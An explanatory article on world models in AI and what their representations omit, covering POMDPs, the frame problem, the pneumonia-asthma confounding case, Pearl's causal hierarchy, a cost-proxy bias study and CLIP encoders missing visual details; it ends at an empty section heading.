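# World models in AI systems and what their representations leave out

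## How an AI system represents the world, and where information is lost

In AI, a world model is a representation of the state of an environment, such as a chessboard or a hospital ward, and a way to predict how that state changes, including in response to actions. A robot with a world model can estimate, before touching a drawer's handle, what will happen if it pulls, and a game-playing program can compare a dozen moves without making any of them.

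The *state* is the set of facts about the world at a given moment that determine what can happen next. For a closed kitchen drawer, these include its position, its weight and whether a latch holds it shut. An *observation* is what sensors or records capture of the state, which is usually only part of it. A photograph of the drawer shows the front panel and handle but not the latch behind them. A *representation* is a set of numbers inside a system that stand for something in the world, such as three coordinates for the handle's position. An AI system computes with representations derived from observations, not with the state itself, and two different states can produce the same observation.

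Researchers usually formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the probability of the next state as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e), where sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the action and e is the environment, and the probability of an observation as p(oₜ | sₜ, e). The agent receives oₜ but may never receive sₜ, so it relies on its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of everything it has observed and done. The history matters because a record of yesterday's failed pull can point to a latch that a single photograph cannot show.

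### From hand-built models to learned ones

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He divided the process into translating events into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into events. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations so that their sum follows the water level. Craik expected every such model to break down somewhere. He also warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. The image of a closed drawer is such a symbol, because the drawer looks the same with or without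 a latch.

Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. Terry Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* described what became known as SHRDLU, an MIT program that answered questions and carried out commands in ordinary English about coloured blocks on a table. As *SHRDLU the Robot* explains, the computer simulated both the robot arm and the table, so the program used no sensors, and the blocks had no details for a sensor to miss. Planning programs of the same period worked in a similar way. Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 planner, described in *Business World Model* (2026), listed the preconditions and effects of each action and then searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal.

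Listing the effects of actions raises the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969: how to state what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with one rule for how painting affects an object's colour and another for how moving affects its position. If the program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add a "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, and M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) grants that a designer can write the axioms out when there are only a few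 actions and properties, but 50 actions and 200 properties would require nearly 10,000.

Logicians have largely solved this version with default rules, under which a property stays as it was unless there is evidence of a change. The wider problem of deciding which facts to check after an action remains. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it must update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it. If it revises only the facts its goal directly involves, it will miss the spoon, but if it rechecks every stored fact after every movement, the computation becomes impossible once it stores enough facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no one can decide in advance which facts to check, since anything could turn out to be relevant. People also overlook consequences and manage well enough, but that doesn't help a designer decide what to leave out.

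By the late 1980s the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, and Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his slogan that "the world is its own best model". Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. They were made of parallel processes, each connected to the world through its own perception and action. He later objected to critics who thought he allowed no representation at all. In a passage reprinted in a historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, he accepts "partial models of the world" but rejects the representation schemes of traditional AI. His approach deals well with stale information, because a robot that keeps looking does not depend on an old description. It helps less with facts that the sensors cannot reach, such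 as a latch hidden inside a closed drawer.

World models came back into use once AI systems could learn them. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990, learned a model from real experience and used it to generate additional practice. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a network that compressed images, a memory that predicted how the compressed images would change, and a controller that chose actions. Designers of such systems no longer specify what the model should contain, so training determines what it includes and what it omits.

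### Disagreement over the term

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* described the lack of a precise, shared definition as a fundamental obstacle to research on generative world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces much of the confusion to a difference in purpose. Some researchers want a model to make sense of the present by forming a compact representation of the objects in a scene, their relations and the relevant hidden facts. They treat prediction mainly as a training signal. Others want a model to predict the future, and they judge it by the futures it generates.

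A system can succeed at either task and fail at the other. A model might track a latch correctly but render the drawer badly, or a video generator might produce a realistic video of a drawer sliding open when the latch should have kept it shut. The Shanghai team argues that understanding should come first and that prediction should test it. That order suits robotics, where a realistic video of the wrong event is of little use, but a studio that wants realistic video has no particular reason to accept it.

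Researchers also disagree about what a world model should predict. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, contrasts two views. NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate videos. Hafner and colleagues require predictions that depend on actions, and they predict internal representations instead of raw images. Yann LeCun likewise considers reconstructing every pixel a waste of capacity.

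In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell compares models by the questions they can answer, an approach she takes from the MIT professor Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system is enough to find the planet nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show the planets' relative positions at different points in their orbits. Finding out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

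Papers make different claims about world models, and evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the others. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by the fidelity of its images, while a reinforcement-learning researcher, who trains systems by trial and error on a reward, asks whether it improves performance on a task. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) identifies six separate claims that papers make under the name "world model", including that a model generates realistic video, that it can rank competing control programs, and that its internal state preserves the structure a task requires.

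The term also covers *implicit world models*, which nobody set out to build. Researchers infer them from a trained system's behaviour or internal numbers. For instance, some have looked for a representation of the board inside a language model that plays Othello.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose a person asks a kitchen robot to fetch a spoon that is in a closed drawer. Information about the drawer goes through several conversions before the robot first moves, and each conversion can lose some of it.

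A camera facing a drawer records light from its front, so the image doesn't show the latch, the weight of the contents or the friction of the runners. No later step can recover these properties from the image alone. At best, the system can guess whether there is a latch from how often similar-looking drawers have one. Robotics researchers have built test environments with such hidden properties. *AdaManip* (2025) simulates objects such as microwaves and windows whose lock state a robot cannot infer by looking. *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) introduces a set of 100 objects, half of which have altered joint axes but look the same as before, so that two objects that look alike move differently.

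The system then converts the image into numbers, a step called *encoding*. It might, for example, shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels and store three colour values for each pixel. If the original is 1,920 pixels wide and spans one metre of cabinet, a two-millimetre gap at the side of the drawer covers almost four pixels before shrinking and less than half a pixel afterwards. A system that needs the gap to tell whether the drawer is slightly open may no longer be able to detect it.

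Many models also cut their input into *tokens*, units from a fixed list. A text model might split "unlatched" into "un", "latch" and "ed", and a robot model might assign the height of a handle to one of 256 equal bins. If the bins cover one metre, each is about four millimetres wide, and handles at 41.2 and 41.4 centimetres become the same token.

A learned world model compresses this input further. Its *latent state* is the internal summary that it carries from one step to the next. This might be 500 numbers, which should differ before and after a failed pull. The information kept in the latent state depends on what training rewarded. *Physical AI* (2026), the Shanghai team's longer monograph, points out that a model may predict short videos well by copying the background and continuing smooth motions, while ignoring contact between objects. If every heavy container in the training data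 is red, a model may use colour to predict whether a lift will succeed, and it will then make the wrong prediction for a heavy blue one.

A latent state can also merge possibilities that the robot needs to keep apart. In a POMDP, the ideal summary is a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state given the agent's past actions and observations. The agent updates the belief by predicting the effect of its action, then correcting that prediction with the next observation. If a cup may be in either of two places, the belief gives each place a probability. A model that stores only the average position may direct the robot's hand into an obstacle between the two places.

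Predicting further ahead adds more errors. A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which each step starts from the model's previous prediction, with no new observations to correct it. For example, a model might predict that the hand reaches the handle, then that the drawer slides out, then that the spoon comes into view. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step rollout would be entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time. Even a perfect predictor will go wrong if its starting point is wrong. If it starts from an unlatched drawer when the real one is latched, it will predict that the drawer opens and reveals the spoon.

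Finally, a planner chooses an action. An accurate forecast that the drawer will stick doesn't help if the planner doesn't use it, or if the engineers gave the robot a command for pulling but none for pressing a release button.

When the robot keeps tugging at a latched drawer, the fault could lie at any of these stages. According to *Physical AI*, a wrong texture with a correct trajectory suggests a fault in the part that produces images, a wrong contact suggests one in the state or the dynamics, and a correct prediction that never influences action suggests one in the connection to the planner. Engineers still have to test these diagnoses because errors spread from one part to another.

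To examine a latent state more directly, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. They might save the latent state before 1,000 pulls, label each drawer as latched or unlatched, and fit a classifier to the labels. If half the drawers are latched and the classifier is right about half the time on new ones, either the latent state lacks information about the latch or it holds that information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A high score would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

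### When an omission does harm

Every representation leaves out nearly everything about what it represents. Most of these omissions do not matter, but whether a particular one is safe depends on how the representation is used. *Physical AI* gives the example of a logo on a cup, which may be irrelevant to whether the cup will spill but essential to someone who has to identify a reagent.

A *sufficient representation* is one that keeps every distinction needed to answer a given set of questions or reach a given set of goals. The monograph offers a mathematical criterion for the part of this that a model's designer controls. Let h be the history, E(h) the summary that the system computes from it, A a sequence of actions and y the answer to a question about what follows. Leaving aside fixed background conditions, the criterion requires

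p(y | h, A) ≈ p(y | E(h), A)

for every question and every action sequence on a declared list. In other words, the system can discard the full history, keep the summary, and make nearly the same predictions. The criterion compares the summary with the history and not with the world, so it cannot detect a loss at the sensor. If nothing in the history bears on the latch, a summary can meet the criterion perfectly and still leave the robot unable to tell a latched drawer from an unlatched one.

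An omission does harm when two situations share a representation but call for different answers or actions, and the system meets both. Take a drawer that opens on 90 per cent of pulls when it is unlatched and never when it is latched. The robot's representation keeps the colour and position of each drawer but not the latch, and neither colour nor position gives any clue to the latch. Half the drawers are latched. The best prediction available to the robot, for every drawer, is

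0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45.

The 45% estimate is correct on average, since about 450 of 1,000 drawers will open. For any single drawer, it is 45 percentage points too low if the drawer is unlatched and 45 points too high if it is latched.

More data of the same kind will not fix this. After 100 pulls on different drawers, the robot's estimate of the average has a standard error of about five percentage points; after 10,000 pulls, it is about half a point. The estimate converges on 45 per cent for every drawer, instead of 90 for unlatched drawers and zero for latched ones, because the records don't distinguish the two. A larger network with the same inputs has the same limit. The average squared error of its forecasts cannot fall below 0.2475, whereas a robot that could read the latch would reach 0.045. A check of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since the robot predicts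 45 per cent and 45 per cent of drawers open. The problem might become visible only in another kitchen. If nine drawers in ten are latched there, the true rate is 9 per cent, but the robot still predicts 45.

How much the omission lowers the robot's score depends on what else the robot can do. Suppose an open drawer is worth one point, and the robot can press a release button before it pulls, with a penalty of 0.2 points. Without information about the latch, its best policy is to press the button every time, for an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. With that information, it would press only for latched drawers and average 0.8, so the omission lowers its score by an average of 0.1 points per drawer. If there were no penalty, the robot could always press the button without losing points. Colour and position would then be sufficient for this goal, but still not for predicting the result of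 pulling without pressing the button.

A different kind of data does help. *Physical AI* describes a simulation study by Xu and colleagues. In a curve fitted to the results, the number of demonstrations a robot needs grows without bound as the required precision approaches a limit set by the whole system. Adding a wrist camera shifted that limit towards finer precision. The monograph therefore advises researchers to consider that a plateau in performance may be due to missing sensing, an inadequate model or an unsuitable objective, as well as too little data.

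Pulling the drawer can serve as the extra sensor, provided that the robot remembers the result. An unlatched drawer resists one pull in ten and a latched drawer resists every pull, so after one failure the probability of a latch rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If repeated pulls on an unlatched drawer succeed or fail independently, the chance that a second pull will work is about 8 per cent. A robot that stores only colour and position would still predict 45 per cent, even after five failures. Similarly, in *AdaManip* the robot has to pull the microwave's handle to find out whether the door is locked, and press a button if it is.

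Remembering the failure is enough only if the true cause is among the explanations the robot can consider. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) gives a robot a list of hypotheses for each part that might move. The part may be free, jammed, or released by another movement the robot knows, such as lifting the drawer or turning a knob. The list also includes UNSEEN, the hypothesis that the part is released by a movement the robot has not been told about. Without UNSEEN, a robot can respond to repeated failures only by shifting its probabilities among the causes already on its list.

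## Hospital records that hid the effect of treatment

Hospital records can leave out the treatment that kept a patient alive. A model trained on them may then attribute the patient's survival to something else.

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh were looking for ways to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia, which led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions a year in the United States. They wanted to predict each arriving patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Low-risk patients would get antibiotics and advice to call if they did not feel better (Caruana, 2017).

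Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The records included 46 facts about each patient from the first 48 hours, such as age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings, and whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days. About 11 per cent did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression (a standard statistical technique), neural networks and a program that learned if-then rules. Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive. When the selection covered about 30 per cent of patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died, and this held for every model.

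The rule learner also did well by the standard that mattered to doctors, who wanted a death rate of about 1 per cent or less among patients labelled low-risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) reported in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that one set of rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, of whom 15 had died.

However, these patients were all inpatients. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their model had learned to predict death among people in hospital. To use such a model for decisions about home care, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption is reasonable for a patient who would recover anywhere, but it fails for a patient whose risk is low because of hospital treatment.

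### The asthma rule

On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The 46 facts recorded about each patient did not include whether they had been in intensive care, so a model could only associate the low death rate with asthma.

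The researchers found the rule that asthma lowers risk because they could read the rule learner's output. The neural networks were more accurate but much harder to inspect. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, since the rule learner had.

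The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as removing the asthma field or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. They decided to use only models they could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

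Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a more flexible model that people could still read. It adds up separate scores:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how the score changes with one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A doctor can inspect, delete or redraw any curve. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are harder to read. It too had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

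It had also learned to associate chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the curves. Other curves reflected decisions by hospital staff. Risk was lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well.

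The evidence for the asthma story is limited. The rule does not appear in the 1997 paper, although Caruana was an author of both papers and the 2015 model found the same pattern. The explanation about intensive care comes from medical knowledge and can't be confirmed from the 46 facts. A doctor can correct the asthma score by setting it to zero or making it positive, but can't use the data to decide which is right or how positive the score should be. Readable models also depend on someone noticing that a curve looks wrong, and doctors may miss a misleading curve that matches their expectations.

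### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people with pneumonia arrive at a hospital, and 1,000 of them have asthma. Under ordinary care, 20 per cent of the asthmatic patients would die, but intensive care reduces this to 5 per cent. Among the other patients, 11 per cent die under ordinary care. The doctors know asthma is dangerous, so they send every asthmatic patient to intensive care.

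| Patients | Number | Care they receive | Deaths | Death rate in the records | Death rate under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | Intensive | 50 | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | Ordinary | 990 | 11% | 11% |

A model trained on asthma and deaths alone will predict a risk of 5 per cent for asthmatic patients and 11 per cent for everyone else. Both figures are correct for this hospital and would be accurate on a test set of other patients from the same wards. If the hospital then starts sending home anyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent, all 1,000 asthmatic patients go home. Even if home care is as good as ordinary hospital care, about 200 of them die instead of 50. The predictions were accurate only while the hospital gave these patients intensive care.

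Deleting the asthma field does not solve the problem. The model would then predict the overall rate of 10.4 per cent for everyone, which is about half the true 20 per cent risk of an asthmatic patient under ordinary care. Adding a field for intensive care does not help either. Every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, so a model cannot learn their risk under ordinary care from these records, or from more records of patients treated the same way.

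The records are also misleading about intensive care. Patients in intensive care died at a rate of 5 per cent and the others at 11 per cent, so intensive care seems to save 6 patients in every 100. Among asthmatic patients, it saves 15 in every 100. Asthma is a *confounder* in this comparison, meaning a factor that influences both a recorded feature (here, whether a patient gets intensive care) and the outcome, so that their correlation is misleading about cause. Intensive care is a step between asthma and death, since asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. It is not a confounder of that link, because it does not cause asthma.

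### Observing and intervening

A doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs to know how often similar patients would die if the hospital sent them home, not just how often they died in the past. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these two probabilities different notation. P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome y among cases where someone observes x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when someone makes x happen.

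*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses two dice to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. If the dice add up to two, both must show one, so they certainly match. If someone reports the sum as two whatever the dice show, the chance that the dice match is still one in six, because the report does not change them.

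Pearl distinguished three levels of question: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what tends to occur together, and doing covers the effects of actions. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment.

Records of how patients fared under one policy generally don't show how they would fare under another. Suppose two hospitals send all their asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 5 per cent die. At the first, 20 per cent would die without intensive care. At the second, asthma happens to be harmless, and 5 per cent would die whatever care they received. The two hospitals have identical records, but if each stopped using intensive care for 1,000 asthmatic patients, about 150 more patients would die at the first and no more would die at the second.

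Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, the causal hierarchy theorem. Roughly, it states that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined, no matter how much of that data is collected. "Almost always" has a precise mathematical sense here. Systems in which the lower level does settle the higher one exist, but they are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of causes.

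The theorem still allows people to learn about causes from records, but someone has to add information that the observed frequencies do not contain. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, likewise describe each level of the causal hierarchy as requiring more detailed information than the one below. This is still the starting point in the field. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

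A second example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows what an assumption can add. In an imaginary population, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of these patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. A drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. If everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. Doctors give the drug to most patients with high blood pressure and to few of the others. About 74 per cent of patients who take it survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not, so the drug looks effective.

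Suppose an analyst knows that, apart from chance, doctors chose whom to treat only by blood pressure. The analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and weight the results by how common each group is. High blood pressure affects 23.75 per cent of the population. With the drug, all of these patients survive, as do about 1.6 per cent of the others:

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25.

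Without it, the survival rates are 70 per cent and about 30.7 per cent:

0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 ≈ 0.40.

We can now correctly calculate from the records that the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. This result depends on the database including blood pressure and on the assumption about how doctors chose treatment. If doctors had also relied on an unrecorded sign of resistance, the result could be wrong, and nobody could detect the mistake from the survival figures.

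A randomised trial removes the need for the assumption about doctors' choices, because chance decides who gets a treatment, regardless of how ill they are. Cooper and colleagues considered randomly assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home, but concluded that this would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model's advice and comparing how the two groups' patients fared. This would test whether the advice helps without forcing any doctor to send a dangerously ill patient home.

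Even a perfect trial would not answer questions of the third kind. In the drug example, about 2 per cent of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug. That figure comes from knowing the full causal mechanism, because nobody can give the drug to patients who have already died.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The models in the pneumonia project at least predicted an outcome that mattered in its own right. In other cases, the care patients receive distorts the outcome itself, which can happen when engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

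In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital they examined automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

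The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm's cost predictions were fair by one common standard, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

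At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to problems such as low trust in the health system and the way some doctors perceive Black patients. A patient who needs care but does not get it costs less, so the algorithm gave that patient a lower score.

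To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also tested the effect of changing the label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. They trained new models in the same way on the same data, again without race. One predicted total cost and another predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs,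 compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model.

Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

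A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy that depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed the patient's illnesses, so someone with poor access to care may again look healthier than they are. The programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But even a perfect measure of need would not show how much a nurse's visits would improve a particular patient's health.

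### What richer records can and cannot fix

The problem in the Obermeyer study was the use of cost to measure need, not a lack of detail in the claims data, which already covered diagnoses, procedures and drugs. A longer medical history would have improved the prediction of cost without making cost a better measure of need.

More detail would help in the pneumonia case, because the records left out the treatment. Cooper and colleagues planned to use data from another study that covered both inpatients and outpatients, and to predict outcomes separately for each group. With such data, a model can compare similar patients who received different care.

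Records that include patients' care can also mislead. Caruana and colleagues trained another model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It learned from the records of 195,901 patients, with 3,956 facts about each, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and drugs. It gave one patient a 93 per cent chance of returning, and the six facts that raised the score most were all drugs, mainly for cancer and its treatment. The doses were high because the patient was seriously ill, but someone who read the scores as effects might conclude that stopping the drugs would keep the patient out of hospital. Recorded care could therefore make a useful treatment look harmful, whereas missing information about care made a dangerous illness look protective in the pneumonia records. The researchers warn that the model is not causal and that human experts have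 to work out the reasons behind its predictions.

How much a treatment record helps depends on why patients received different treatments. Suppose the doctors in the invented example keep 100 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients on ordinary care. If they choose those patients at random, about 20 will die, and a model given the treatment field can learn that ordinary care is much more dangerous for asthmatic patients. If they choose the 100 mildest cases, perhaps only five will die, and ordinary care will look as safe as intensive care. A field for severity would help correct this if it reflected what the doctors noticed when they chose.

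The same limit applies to a model that reads a patient's whole history as a sequence of events and predicts what comes next. Trained on this hospital's records, it might correctly predict that an asthmatic patient with pneumonia will usually go to intensive care, recover and go home. If a doctor then replaces "intensive care" with "sent home" in the sequence, the model has to predict what follows an event that the hospital's doctors avoided for such patients. Any such sequences in its training data would probably come from patients the doctors had judged well enough to leave.

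## Image and text encoders that discard visible details

The pneumonia records left out the fact that mattered, but a model can also receive a fact and still answer as if it hadn't. For example, a photograph may clearly show which way a dog is facing, yet an AI system can get the direction wrong because it lost that detail when converting the image into numbers, or because it kept the detail but failed to use it.

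### How a vision-language model reads a picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a question in words, and answers in words. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design of open-source models as three connected parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

A typical encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The encoder is a neural network that passes information between patches over many layers, so the numbers for a patch on a dog's ear come to depend on the rest of the dog. It outputs a list of numbers, called a vector, for each patch. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the 256 image vectors together with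 the question and produces an answer one token at a time.

Developers often leave a ready-made encoder unchanged while they train the rest of a model. What the encoder keeps therefore depends on the task it was first trained on, which was unrelated to answering questions. For CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and many later models adopted, that task was matching pictures with captions.

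### What caption matching rewards

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on captioned images from the web. Each produces a single vector for a whole image or a whole caption. During training, the system takes a batch of images with their captions and calculates a similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. The probability it gives to the correct caption for image i is

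exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the system favours the most similar caption. Training adjusts both encoders to raise this probability, along with the matching probability of finding the right image for each caption.

Suppose a batch contains images of a dog on a beach, a red bus, a bowl of fruit and a wedding. To pick the caption "a dog on a beach" for the first image, the system needs to detect a dog, and perhaps sand, but not which way the dog is facing. If the batch instead contains two dogs on beaches, one facing left and one facing right, and both captions read "a dog on a beach", direction still doesn't help, because neither caption mentions it.

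More data of this kind would not change the result. The ideal similarity between an image and a caption depends on the ratio p(caption | image) / p(caption), which measures how much more often people write that caption for that image than for images in general. If people write the same captions equally often for left-facing and right-facing dogs, the ratio is the same for both. An encoder that gives the two dogs identical vectors can then match captions as well as one that separates them, but its vectors don't show which way a dog faces. Exact counts and positions have the same problem, since people write "a flock of birds" far more often than "23 birds".

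An encoder trained to match images with captions can drop such details, but it doesn't have to. It might keep which way a dog is facing as a by-product of recognising the head and tail, so researchers have to test each encoder to find out what it has kept.

### Image pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pictures that look different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. They measured visual difference with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors and below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

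For each pair, the researchers then picked out a difference that CLIP seemed to miss and wrote a question about it with two possible answers. One question asked whether a dog was facing left or right, and another whether a butterfly's wings were closer to open or closed. The test had 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent, and a model that always gave both images the same answer would score zero.

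Four volunteers answered an average of 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly, so they got both questions right in at least 91 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model in late 2023, got 38.7 per cent of the pairs right. Google's Gemini also beat chance, which is 25 per cent, but the other models all scored below it. Swapping the order of the two answers barely changed GPT-4V's score.

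Tong and colleagues tested whether larger encoders would solve the problem. They sorted the questions into nine kinds and tested ten CLIP-style encoders on 15 image pairs of each kind. For each pair, the encoders had to match the two images with two short descriptions. The best encoder matched 11 of the 15 pairs on an object's state and 10 on colour, but only 4 on direction and 6 on counting. An encoder with five billion parameters matched 2 direction pairs, the same number as the original CLIP, which is less than a tenth its size. This fits the caption explanation, since captions mention colour more often than direction. But the test also depends on the text encoder, which might fail to distinguish "facing left" from "facing right" even if the image encoder does.

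It is harder to show that CLIP caused the full models' errors. LLaVA-1.5, an open-source model built on CLIP, tended to do badly on the same kinds of question as CLIP, with a correlation of 0.87. But that figure rests on only nine kinds of question, some of which may be difficult for other reasons. In a more direct test, the researchers supplied the original LLaVA with patch vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2, and its score rose from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent. Larger images alone raised it only to 6.0. All three scores are below chance, however, so part of the gain could have come from LLaVA varying its answers more, whether or not it did so correctly. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 at the same image size raised the score from 24.7 to 31.3 per cent, or about ten more pairs out of 150.

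A high cosine similarity between two images' vectors does not prove that the encoder has discarded the detail that distinguishes them. Vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and that difference might encode which way a dog is facing. Tong and colleagues also selected their image pairs by comparing vectors for whole images, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a vector for each patch. A detail that is faint in the whole-image vector may be clearer in the patch vectors.

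### Details that survive but go unused

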